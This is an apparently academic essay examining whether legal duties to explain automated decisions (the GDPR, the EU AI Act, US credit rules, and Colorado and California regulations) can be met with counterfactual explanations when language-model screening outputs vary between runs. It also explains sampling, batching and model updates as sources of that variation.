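# Can a duty to give counterfactual explanations apply to generative models whose outputs vary?

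## Counterfactual explanations and the problem of varying outputs

A counterfactual explanation of an automated decision states a small change to the input that would have led to a different result. Suppose a bank's software rejects a loan application from a woman who earns £30,000 a year, and the bank tells her that she would have got the loan if she had earned £45,000. She can use this information, and the bank does not have to describe the inner workings of its software, which in a modern system may consist of millions of numbers that nobody can read as reasons. Some laws require a decision-maker to tell a person how or why it reached a decision about them (an explanation duty), and a counterfactual explanation is a natural candidate for meeting such a duty.

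Counterfactual explanations are hard to apply to generative models, which are AI systems that produce text, images or other content. Large language models, which produce text, already screen job applications, and they can return different outputs for the same input. If a second run on the same application might have led to the opposite decision, it is unclear what it means to tell the applicant that a different application would have led to that decision, and whether any such statement can be true.

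### The definition and its purposes

The loan example comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a paper in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology that later work on language models starts from. The paper defines a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the system returned score p because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned score p′ if those variables had had certain other values and everything else had stayed the same. Many statements fit this definition for any one decision. The ideal one changes as little as possible and describes the "closest possible world" in which the result is different, a phrase the paper borrows from the philosophy of counterfactuals.

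In symbols, let x be the actual input, f the model and y′ the desired result. The counterfactual explanation is then the nearest input x′ for which f(x′) = y′. Wachter and colleagues find it by solving

arg min over x′, max over λ, of  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is the squared gap between the model's output for x′ and the desired result, y′. The second, d(x, x′), is the distance between the changed input and the actual one. The weight λ sets how much the gap counts relative to the distance. In practice, one keeps the model fixed and solves for x′, then raises λ and solves again until the model's output for x′ is close enough to y′.

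Much depends on how one measures distance. The paper's first suggestion is to add up the changes to all the variables, after dividing each change by how much that variable typically varies across the data (its median absolute deviation, or MAD):

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

A sum of this kind favours solutions that leave most variables unchanged, so the explanation is short enough to state in a sentence. The paper tests the method on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grades and their score on the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. The target was an average prediction. For one student with an LSAT score of 39, the search returned a single change, an LSAT score of 34. For another, a black student with a score of 28 and a prediction well below average, it returned two changes, an LSAT score of 33.5 and being white.

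Wachter and colleagues say counterfactual explanations should help a person understand why a decision was made, give grounds for contesting it, and show what the person could change to get the desired result from the same model in future. The black student's explanation serves the second purpose rather well, since it is evidence that the prediction depended on race. But an explanation that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts on which the result depends. The third purpose comes close to a promise that the applicant will get the loan if they reapply with an income of £45,000 and the bank has not changed its model.

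All of this assumes that f has exactly one value for each input. The law school network meets this condition because, once trained, it always returns the same prediction for the same student. One can therefore check an explanation by entering x′ and looking at the result.

### How a language model produces its output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, illustrates this with the fragment "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The network gives each word a raw score, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

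The program then chooses a token, usually by sampling, because always taking the most likely one tends to produce generic and repetitive text. As Jurafsky and Martin describe it, the program generates a random number and picks a word according to the probabilities, so that "all" comes up 44% of the time and "that" 8%. The program adds the chosen token to the text, the network computes new probabilities for the next token, and the cycle repeats until the program draws a special token that marks the end. Because each choice affects the probabilities computed after it, one unlikely word near the beginning can change the rest of the text.

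The probability a model assigns to a whole text is the product of the probabilities it assigns to the successive tokens. The model's output distribution for a given input is the set of probabilities it assigns to all possible outputs. The random draw is the set of random numbers that selects one output from this distribution in a given run.

A setting called the temperature, τ, spreads or concentrates the output distribution. The program divides every raw score uᵢ by τ before it applies the softmax:

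probability of token i = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

A temperature of τ = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At τ = 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at τ = 0.1 it rises to 0.95. At τ = 10, the four words are almost equally likely. Division by zero is undefined, so by convention a temperature of zero means that the program always takes the most likely token.

The random numbers are usually pseudo-random, meaning that a computer calculates them by a fixed rule from a starting value called the seed. The same seed yields the same sequence. Resampling means running the model again on the same input to get a new output, as happens when someone presses "regenerate" in a chatbot.

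Engineers who work with deployed models do not count on a temperature of zero to eliminate variation. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four openly available models as résumé screeners at temperature zero, but still ran each model 20 times on every résumé because the answers could differ between calls. The causes of this variation lie in the hardware and software rather than in sampling.

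### A job application with fixed numbers

Suppose a company uses a language model to screen job applications. The model receives the job description and one applicant's file, then writes a short assessment that ends in "reject" or "advance". The wording will differ on almost every run, but the applicant cares about the last word. The probability of rejection for a file x, written R(x), is the total probability of all assessments that end in "reject".

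The company runs the model once on the applicant's file, and the model rejects it. She asks why. The company considers two changes to the file. Change A adds two more years of experience. Change B rewords the summary at the top and leaves her qualifications as they were. Over a very large number of runs, the results would be these:

| Input | Reject | Advance |
|---|---|---|
| Actual file | 70% | 30% |
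| Change A: two more years of experience | 20% | 80% |
| Change B: reworded summary | 60% | 40% |

The percentages are invented, but real models do pass an application on one run and reject it on the next. In *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, Gao and Jiang (2026) ran two screening procedures three times each on 191 deliberately borderline applications, using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. When two copies of the model argued the employer's and the candidate's sides before the decision, 28 applications got mixed results with GPT-5.5 and 21 with Opus 4.7. With a single call to the model per run, only 2 and 5 did, but this procedure passed so few applications that there was little room for disagreement. When its pass mark was lowered so that it passed about as many applications as the other procedure, the counts rose to 15 and 14. Most applications therefore got the same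 result every time, and the applicant with a 70% chance of rejection belongs to a minority near the borderline. Three runs will miss some of that minority, because an application with a true rejection rate of 70% gives three identical results 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³).

Chen and Xiao (2026) tested changes similar to Change B in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*. They wrote up 102 fictional candidates in several styles, keeping each candidate's skills and experience the same, and had six small open models score every version. Changing only the presentation altered between 28.5% and 45.6% of the comparisons between two candidates. Such a change can mean only that a tie became a narrow lead, and a shift in ranking need not turn a rejection into a pass. Still, the result makes a ten-point effect from a reworded summary quite believable.

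If the company tests change B by running the model once on the reworded file, the model has a four in ten chance of advancing the applicant. If it does, the company could report that a better summary would have got the applicant through. But rerunning the model on the original file has a three in ten chance of advancing the applicant, so most of the successes in this test would come from random variation between runs.

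The optimisation does worse because it can return the applicant's actual file as the counterfactual. That file is at distance zero from itself, and it yields the desired result in 30% of runs. If the search hits one of those runs, both terms of the objective are zero and it can stop, with the explanation that the applicant would have got through if she had submitted the same application.

Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, found the same problem with generated stories. They prompted GPT-2, an early language model, with "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times, and had a second program rate how negative each story was. Most were negative and some were positive. When they removed the word "horrible", the average rating moved from negative to positive, but many stories were still negative. So one cannot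 say that removing the word changes a story from negative to positive, because it does so only sometimes, and some stories would have been positive anyway.

### The charge of incoherence

A duty to give counterfactual explanations may seem to make no sense for generative models whose outputs vary.

1. To give a counterfactual explanation is to state that, if the input had been x′ instead of x, the result would have been different.
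2. Such a statement presupposes that the system has exactly one result for each input. Without one, there is no fact about what the result would have been.
3. A language model that samples its output does not have one result for each input. It has an output distribution.
4. The explanation duty, applied to a decision made with such a model, requires a statement of this kind.
5. Therefore the duty, applied to such a decision, has no determinate content: nothing the decision-maker could say would count as fulfilling it.

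The argument is valid, or close to it, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of its four premises, each of which can be disputed.

One objection to premise 1 is that an explanation need not mention a different result. It could instead cite a lower probability of rejection, since R(x) has one value for every file: 0.70 for the actual one and 0.20 with change A. Goethals and colleagues take this approach. They compute a score over many runs, and count a set of words in the prompt as an explanation if removing those words moves the score across a chosen threshold. The drawback is that the applicant asked about her rejection, which happened once, and the answer concerns a rate.

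Premise 2 is a claim about language and logic, and ordinary speech gives some reason to doubt it. People say "you wouldn't have caught measles if you had had the vaccine" even though they know the vaccine occasionally fails, and nobody thinks they are talking nonsense. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) offers a formal theory along similar lines. It describes a language model as a family of probability distributions, one for each prompt, and one can learn what the model might have produced from another prompt by running it on that prompt. The theory gives counterfactuals about sampled outputs a meaning, but it is less clear that this meaning is enough for a useful explanation. The applicant might have got through with change B, but she might also have got through with no change at all. A useful explanation needs to establish what would have happened,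 or else include some account of how probable an outcome must be for the fact that it might have happened to matter.

Premise 3 seems to be a technical fact, and Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) give it some support in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*. In their example, a model names blue as its favourite colour and adds that blue is the colour of the sea. If the model is given the same answer again, unaltered up to the word "blue", it may well continue differently. They argue that ordinary generation does not determine what the model would have written if something earlier had been different. Their solution is to record the random numbers from the first run and reuse them on the changed input. The input and the random numbers together then determine a single output, so f is again a function, but with two arguments. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From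 Language Models* (2024) describes a similar method, which infers from the finished text random numbers that could have produced it. A defender of premise 3 will reply that the applicant submitted a file without any random numbers, and will ask why that particular draw should be held constant.

A more modest objection to premise 3 is that it is sometimes false in practice. Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, and the average score that one model gave it fell from 72.0 to 59.5. Yet when they asked the same model for a yes or no, it shortlisted every version of that résumé on every run. In a case like this, the model behaves as a function with respect to the decision, even if its wording varies. The argument therefore applies at most to cases where the decision itself varies between runs.

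Premise 4 is a claim about law, so facts about sampling cannot establish it. Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations as a good way to inform people, but did not claim that any statute required them. They read the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as containing no binding right to an explanation at all. If a duty leaves the form of the explanation open, a decision-maker might fulfil it with another kind of explanation. The argument would then show only that counterfactual explanations are unsuitable for generative models whose outputs vary.

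## What the law asks a decision-maker to explain

Premise 4 of that argument is false for the main European and American laws. Each requires a decision-maker to tell people something about how or why it reached a decision about them, but none requires a counterfactual explanation. The closest is one paragraph in a European judgment of February 2025, which allows a national court to accept such an explanation.

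Giving reasons for a decision is different from giving a counterfactual, even when a program always returns the same result for the same input. Suppose a program rejects every job applicant who has less than three years' experience or no driving licence, and a woman applies with one year's experience and no licence. Her short experience and missing licence are both reasons for the rejection, but neither more experience alone nor a licence alone would have got her through. A counterfactual can also be true without revealing the reasons. An employer might truthfully tell an applicant that a differently worded summary would have got her through, and she would still not know what had counted against her. A law that requires reasons therefore does not by implication require counterfactuals.

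### The judgment in Dun & Bradstreet Austria

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, a person can ask an organisation that makes automated decisions about them for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this gave people a right to an explanation of the decision made about them. Only recital 71 mentions such an explanation, and recitals help courts interpret a regulation but are not binding on their own. Wachter and colleagues concluded in 2017 that no binding right existed. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union reached the opposite conclusion.

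The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in the judgment as CK. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed her automatically and found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked how, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and it sent her a score that suggested very good credit standing. It withheld the rest, claiming trade secrecy. A Vienna court that had to enforce her right appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned her on each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers. The court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires the agency to disclose.

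In paragraph 57 of the judgment, the court recognises "a genuine right to an explanation", which covers both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. The person must therefore learn something about her own case, not just how the software works in general.

Under paragraph 58, she may ask for an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach a specific result. The word "actually" matters for language models because if the company in the running example described the model, the job description and the file but left out the random draw, it would not be describing the procedure it applied. The judgment does not discuss sampling, but its wording makes it hard for an employer to justify omitting the random draw.

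A complete technical account would also fail, because under paragraph 59 neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. So the company could not meet its duty by sending the applicant the model's weights, the prompt and the seed, even if an engineer could use them to reproduce the decision. Under paragraph 61, complexity does not excuse the company from explaining, and the applicant must at least be able to understand which of her personal data it used. These requirements follow from the right's purpose. Article 22(3) of the GDPR lets a person express her point of view on an automated decision and contest it, and the Court reasoned that she can do neither properly without understanding why the decision went against her.

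The Court discusses counterfactuals only in paragraph 62. For profiling of the kind at issue, it wrote, the Viennese court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a variation in her personal data "would have led to a different result". This allows the Viennese court to accept a counterfactual explanation but does not require it to. Another court could find such an explanation inadequate on other facts without contradicting the judgment, and "inter alia" leaves room for other kinds of explanation. In its formal answer, in paragraph 66 and again at the end of the judgment, the Court repeats the words about procedure and principles and does not mention counterfactuals.

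Paragraph 62 is also limited to profiling, which the GDPR defines as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as her economic situation or her performance at work. A language model that assesses job applicants does this, so the paragraph may well apply to it. But the expert in Vienna was expecting a formula that produced one score for CK, and with a single score it is clear what "a different result" means. It is less clear for the job applicant, because the model can give different results for the same file. One could read "extent" broadly, to include how much less likely rejection would have been if the data had been different. I think it more naturally refers to the size of the change to the data, but the judgment contains no guidance on which reading is correct.

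Paragraph 62 also refers only to variations in personal data. A different random draw would have changed the applicant's result too, but random numbers contain no information about her, so a statement about them falls outside the paragraph.

Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024), who advised the Court in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, proposed a stricter test. He argued that the person must be able to check for an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and criteria and the result, and that the explanation should describe how the criteria were weighted. The Court adopted his phrase about a genuine right to an explanation, but its answer includes neither the causal link nor the weighting. It did not reject them, so a later court may still adopt the stricter test. If it does, sampled decisions will be hard to defend. The same model and criteria would sometimes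 have advanced the applicant on the same file, so nobody could confirm from the method and criteria alone that they led to her rejection. The company might reply that the random draw is part of its method. The link would then exist, but she could verify it only if the company had kept a record of the draw.

Paragraph 65 comes closest to addressing varying outputs, although the Court was writing about a different problem. The agency had sent CK a favourable score, but its actual profiling had lost her the contract. The Court held that the information the agency owed her would include an explanation of the difference, and that the agency had to explain how it obtained the actual result.

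Suppose the company answers the job applicant by running the model again and sending her the new assessment, which has a three in ten chance of ending in "advance". If it does, she has two opposite results for the same file, and a good argument under paragraph 65 that the company must explain the difference. The true explanation is that the model samples its output and the company acted on a single sample. Employers may be reluctant to say so, because applicants could object that their chances should not have depended on a random draw. That objection has some basis in the regulation. As Richard de la Tour notes, recital 71 also calls for appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures and for measures that minimise the risk of errors.

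A company that regards part of the answer as a trade secret must give that part to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. An authority could therefore examine prompts and records of runs that the applicant never receives.

### Scores, consumer credit and high-risk systems

The right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* depends on Article 22 of the GDPR, which concerns decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on a person or affect her in a similarly significant way. Recital 71 gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention".

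On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), a case about a German credit agency. As Richard de la Tour summarises the judgment, the Court held that calculating the probability that a person will meet her payment commitments is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on that probability in deciding whether to contract with her. Before the ruling, the word "solely" had seemed to let both agencies and banks easily avoid the rules on automated decisions. An agency could say that it only calculated a score and that the bank took the decision. The bank could point to an employee who signed off the refusal, and it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

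By the same reasoning, a firm that uses a language model to score job applicants and sells the scores to employers could owe the applicants an explanation, even though it never rejects anyone itself. *SCHUFA* concerned creditworthiness, so this would extend the ruling, but it would close the same gap. Much would depend on how the employer uses the score. An employer that discards everyone below a score of 60 draws strongly on it, while a recruiter who reads every file and often departs from the score probably does not.

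Lenders have had a further duty since 20 November 2026, when member states had to start applying Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit. Article 18(8) covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a human takes the final decision. The consumer can demand human intervention, which includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, the chance to state her own view, and a review. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The article does not mention counterfactuals, but a lender whose model would approve an application on one run and refuse the same application on another has a risk to disclose.

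Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions that humans make with the help of AI. It applies when a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system, bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, such as one that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 does not require a counterfactual either. Nor does it apply where other EU law already provides the right to an explanation. Since the GDPR now provides that right for solely automated decisions, Article 86 matters mainly when a recruiter or official uses the model's output to make a decision.

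It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86 and most rules on high-risk systems. An amending law of 2026, the AI Omnibus, then postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the postponement does not cover it, and on the face of the text it has applied since August 2026. But the rule that makes an Annex III system "high-risk" is Article 6, which is in Section 1 of Chapter III. One can argue that no system has that status until December 2027, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to before then. The counterargument is that the legislature chose which sections to postpone and did not postpone Article 86, and that Annex III describes the systems clearly enough without Article 6. An applicant whom a recruiter rejects on a model's advice in December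 2026 therefore has an arguable claim under Article 86, and her claim would be much safer if the rejection came a year later.

### American duties to state reasons

American law approaches explanation through reasons. The oldest relevant duty is in Regulation B, which implements the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A creditor that turns down an applicant must give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Citing internal standards or a failure to reach the qualifying score is not enough. These reasons can fall far short of a counterfactual explanation. Under the regulation's official commentary, the creditor need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and may write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. The creditor may also choose how to select the reasons. It can, for example, pick the factors on which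 the applicant scored furthest below the average of those who only just passed. She then learns where she was weak compared with other applicants, but not what would have got her the loan.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for Regulation B, applied it to AI in two circulars. In 2022, the Bureau said that creditors may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In 2023, it added that creditors may not just tick the nearest item on its sample form if that item does not reflect the actual reason. Both circulars are guidance. The duty comes from the statute and the regulation, so creditors would still have to give specific reasons if the Bureau withdrew the circulars.

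Regulation B covers credit, so it does not help the job applicant. If she lives in Colorado, the state General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* is due to cover her from 1 January 2027, though the law firm Davis Polk treats that date as conditional on the Attorney General finishing the necessary rules in time. The bill replaces a 2024 AI law that never took effect.

The statute covers technology that materially influences a "consequential decision" in fields such as employment, housing, lending and health care. If the decision goes against the person, the deployer has thirty days to send her a plain-language description of the decision and the technology's role in it. The deployer must also tell her how to find out more, including which types of personal data were used, and how to correct errors and seek human review. The statute does not require the deployer to give a counterfactual or the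 principal reasons for the decision.

The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft dated 11 August, would require a deployer to describe the principal reasons for an adverse outcome "with specificity". As in Regulation B, a reference to internal standards would be insufficient, while "credit score and length of employment" would be acceptable. In the draft's employment example, a software developer who misses a promotion learns that the principal reasons were her performance evaluations over six years and her score on a technical test, but not what scores she would have needed.

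Some parts of the draft come close to requiring a counterfactual. If one fact led to automatic denial, the deployer must disclose it. In a sample letter, a home buyer learns that her income exceeds a programme limit of $75,000, so she can infer that a lower income would have removed that obstacle. A deployer that denies someone because information was missing must also say what further information it needs. Both provisions suit rules with a fixed threshold, but a language model that reads a whole file and writes an assessment may have no threshold to report.

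Under the August draft, a deployer would also be in breach if it could not explain how the technology influenced the decision or could not accurately state the principal reasons. Developers should supply instructions for working out the reasoning and primary factors behind an output. The drafters had language models in mind, since their example of a company that must pass documentation along the supply chain is one that builds an application on other firms' models.

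Another provision expressly allows deployers to add statistics, such as the five most common outputs and the percentage of people who received each in the past year. These statistics describe how the system treated different people, so the job applicant could not learn from them that her own file gets through in three runs out of ten. The draft would not prohibit the company from telling her that too.

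These provisions are not final. The Department issued a revised draft on 6 October 2026 and scheduled a hearing for 26 October, and the statute requires the Attorney General to adopt rules by 1 January 2027. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objected to the timetable. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) reports that the Department kept the January date and promised only to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". By contrast, Contestability's comment, *Making review rights usable*, asked for reasons specific to the decision. In its example, an applicant learns only that an employer considered "employment information", when the actual reason was that her record showed four months of relevant experience and the criterion was twelve. If she knew the actual reason, she could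 dispute the record or the way the employer applied the criterion.

California's rules on automated decisions, made under the state's consumer privacy act, also take effect on 1 January 2027. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a person can ask a business what the system is for, how it processed her information to generate the output, including the parameters and the output itself, and how the business used that output. This resembles the European duty to explain a procedure more than the American duty to state reasons. Businesses must normally let people either opt out of the automated process or appeal to a human. In hiring, though, they need not offer either if they use the system solely to assess an applicant's ability to do the job and it works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination, so an applicant may receive an explanation but have no right under these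 rules to opt out or appeal.

The problem of chance remains under duties to state reasons. Suppose the company tells the applicant that the principal reason for her rejection was her limited experience. That claim has support because two more years of experience would have made rejection much less likely. But her experience was equally limited in the runs that would have advanced her. It helps explain why rejection was likely, but not why this run ended in rejection when others would not have. Whether the law also requires the second explanation depends on how one reads "the principal reason for the outcome", and none of these texts was written with this distinction in mind.

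### Which outputs of a generative model are covered

All of these duties arise from a decision that matters to someone, so they depend on how a model's output is used. If a person asks a chatbot how to improve her CV and gets a different answer each time, no one owes her an explanation under these laws, because nobody has decided anything about her. A duty can arise if an employer gives the same model her CV and acts on its assessment, even though the computation may be identical.

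The laws differ in how much human involvement puts a decision outside their scope. The table below shows how they apply to hiring, so it omits the two that cover only credit.

| Law | The model's verdict decides | A recruiter decides with the model's output | A chatbot gives career advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Covered | Covered if the recruiter draws strongly on the output | Not covered |
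| AI Act, Article 86 | Mostly left to the GDPR | Covered, subject to the doubt about dates | Not covered |
| Colorado | Covered | Covered if the output materially influences the decision | Not covered, on two conditions |
| California | Covered | Not covered if the recruiter's involvement is genuine | Not covered |

California has the highest threshold for coverage. Zweifel-Keegan explains that its rules apply only if the technology substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a reviewer, such as a recruiter, knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

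In Colorado, the same recruiter's involvement may make no difference. An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or recommending candidates. The October draft, as Crenshaw describes it, would presume such influence whenever the decision-maker reviewed an output about the person and the outcome was consistent with it, although the deployer could rebut the presumption. Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, because a recruiter may reach the model's conclusion independently. If the model's outputs vary, a recruiter who would have rejected the applicant anyway will agree with the model on most runs and disagree with it on the rest, so whether the presumption applies to the applicant's case depends partly on which output the model happened to produce.

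Colorado's exclusion for chatbots applies only if nobody has contracted, advertised, configured or intended the technology for use in a consequential decision, and a usage policy prohibits such use. A general-purpose chatbot can meet both conditions. But an employer who pastes fifty CVs into one and asks whom to reject intends to use it in a consequential decision, so would have difficulty relying on the exclusion.

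The Colorado statute also excludes tools that people use solely to summarise or organise information for human review. The company might try to use this exclusion by deleting the final word, "reject" or "advance", from the model's assessments and letting a recruiter draw the conclusion. This would fail if the text still amounted to a recommendation, or to some other inference about the applicant that materially influenced the result. A true summary would fall outside the law, but summaries also vary between runs, and one that opens with a gap in the applicant's employment may give the recruiter a worse impression than one that mentions it at the end.

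## Where the variation comes from and whether it can be removed

If the same file always produced the same assessment, the company could test a counterfactual by running the model once. Whether the company can make assessments repeatable depends on why they vary. They can vary because of deliberate sampling, small numerical differences that depend on how a server groups its requests, or changes the provider has made to the model.

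### Sampling, batching and model updates

The share of the variation that comes from sampling differs between models. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, used twelve models to grade 2,377 school essays at least three times each at a temperature of 0.7, then had most of the models regrade some of the essays at temperature zero. Sampling accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation between a model's repeated grades. Only one model became fully repeatable at temperature zero.

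The variation that remains at temperature zero comes from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but a language model performs so many additions for each token that small discrepancies are common.

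The order changes because servers process requests from several users together, in a batch. The size of the batch affects how the software splits long sums into parts, so the numbers computed for one applicant's file can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) distinguishes this from a more familiar problem, in which parallel processors add their results in whatever order they finish. That problem is now uncommon when models generate text. According to *Detent* (2026), the order can also change because the server's scheduler can divide the tokens of a single request differently from one run to the next.

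At temperature zero, a rounding difference matters only if two tokens are almost tied for the highest score, but one such near-tie is enough to change the rest of the text.

Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, published the best-known study of this effect on 10 September 2025 in *Connectionism*, the company's research series. As Nowrin reports in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a set of slides on the study, the experiment gave Qwen3-235B, an open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens and began to diverge at the 103rd. When Horace He replaced the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic, with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the size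 of the batch, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Horace He names varying server load as the main reason nearly all language model services give varying outputs at temperature zero, and adds that the problem is not specific to graphics processors.

So engineers can remove this source of variation, and the resulting slowdown has been shrinking. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that He's first kernels reduced throughput by about 61.5%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running models on servers, adopted the kernels and reduced the overhead to about 34%. In January 2026, *LLM-42* (2026) objected that the technique slowed every request, including those that did not need a repeatable answer, and suggested that this was why operators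 mostly used it for debugging. By June, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, described batch-invariant kernels with minimal overhead. vLLM, another widely used serving program, offers the feature as an option that the operator has to enable, according to its *Batch Invariance* documentation. A company that runs its own screening model can therefore get identical outputs, while one that rents a model over the internet depends on its provider.

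Model updates are a different problem because they change the output distribution itself. A company may request a model by a name that the provider can redirect to a new version without telling anyone. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) requested the "latest" version of a model called Jev and did not log which version answered in its main runs, although a separate check on the same day found only one version.

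In five comparisons between an older and a newer model, Sunkavalli found that the average grade changed by 19 to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. The largest change was a 133-point fall from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, on the same essays and with the same instructions. These versions were openly numbered, so the figures indicate how much an unannounced replacement could change grades, but not how often one happens. During the study, the provider blocked access to one of the older models, so Sunkavalli could not run it again.

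If this happens to the company's screening model, the probability that it rejects the applicant's file may no longer be 70%. No number of new runs will recover the old figure, because the company would be testing a different model from the one that rejected her.

### How often the decision changes

The wording of an output can vary much more than the decision it contains. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) gave five models eight multiple-choice tests, ten times each, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. They counted the questions on which all ten texts were identical, and those on which all ten chose the same option. With worked examples in its prompt, GPT-4o produced identical texts for 37% of puzzles about the order of three objects, but chose the same option every time for 99.6%. The figures were 5% and 67% in professional accounting,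 and 0% and 50% in college mathematics.

These models are now old, and Atil and colleagues could only guess at the cause, but their guess has held up well. When they ran a small Llama model on their own machines without the usual server optimizations, its outputs were identical, as one would expect from He's account of batching.

In the hiring example, two independent runs disagree when the first rejects the applicant and the second advances her, or the reverse. If the probability of rejection is p, the probability of this is

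p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

For the applicant's actual file, this is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. It is 0.32 with two more years of experience (change A) and 0.48 with the reworded summary (change B). The maximum is 0.5, when rejection and advancement are equally likely. For a file with a 99% chance of rejection, it is 0.02.

In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) used GPT-6 Luna and the more expensive GPT-6.1 Sol to score 572 real CVs for jobs in eleven occupations. Each model scored each CV seven times, and the CV was labelled "fit" or "not fit" according to each score. 5.6% of Luna's labels differed from the one that the same CV received most often, compared with 1.7% of Sol's. The average chance that two runs disagree about a CV is between one and two times these percentages, or roughly 6% to 11% for Luna and 2% to 3% for Sol.

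The same scores produced much less stable shortlists. Ul Haq and colleagues ranked the CVs for each job and took the top five by average score as the reference shortlist. In a typical run, 29.6% of those candidates fell outside the top five with Luna and 18.3% with Sol, partly because many candidates had tied scores at the cut-off. A candidate can also lose her place because someone else's score went up. An employer that has to explain why she missed the shortlist must therefore account for random variation in the other candidates' assessments as well as in hers, which a counterfactual about her own file does not cover.

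Grading can be fairly stable if the task consists of many small judgements. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model graded 435 exam scripts four times by checking explicit yes-or-no criteria. It gave 94.7% of the candidates the same pass-or-fail result all four times. The nearest evidence for consumer finance concerns complaints rather than loans. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) ran GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero and had it choose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and a payment. When Priest later resubmitted identical complaints, the model chose the same remedy in 97.2% of cases.

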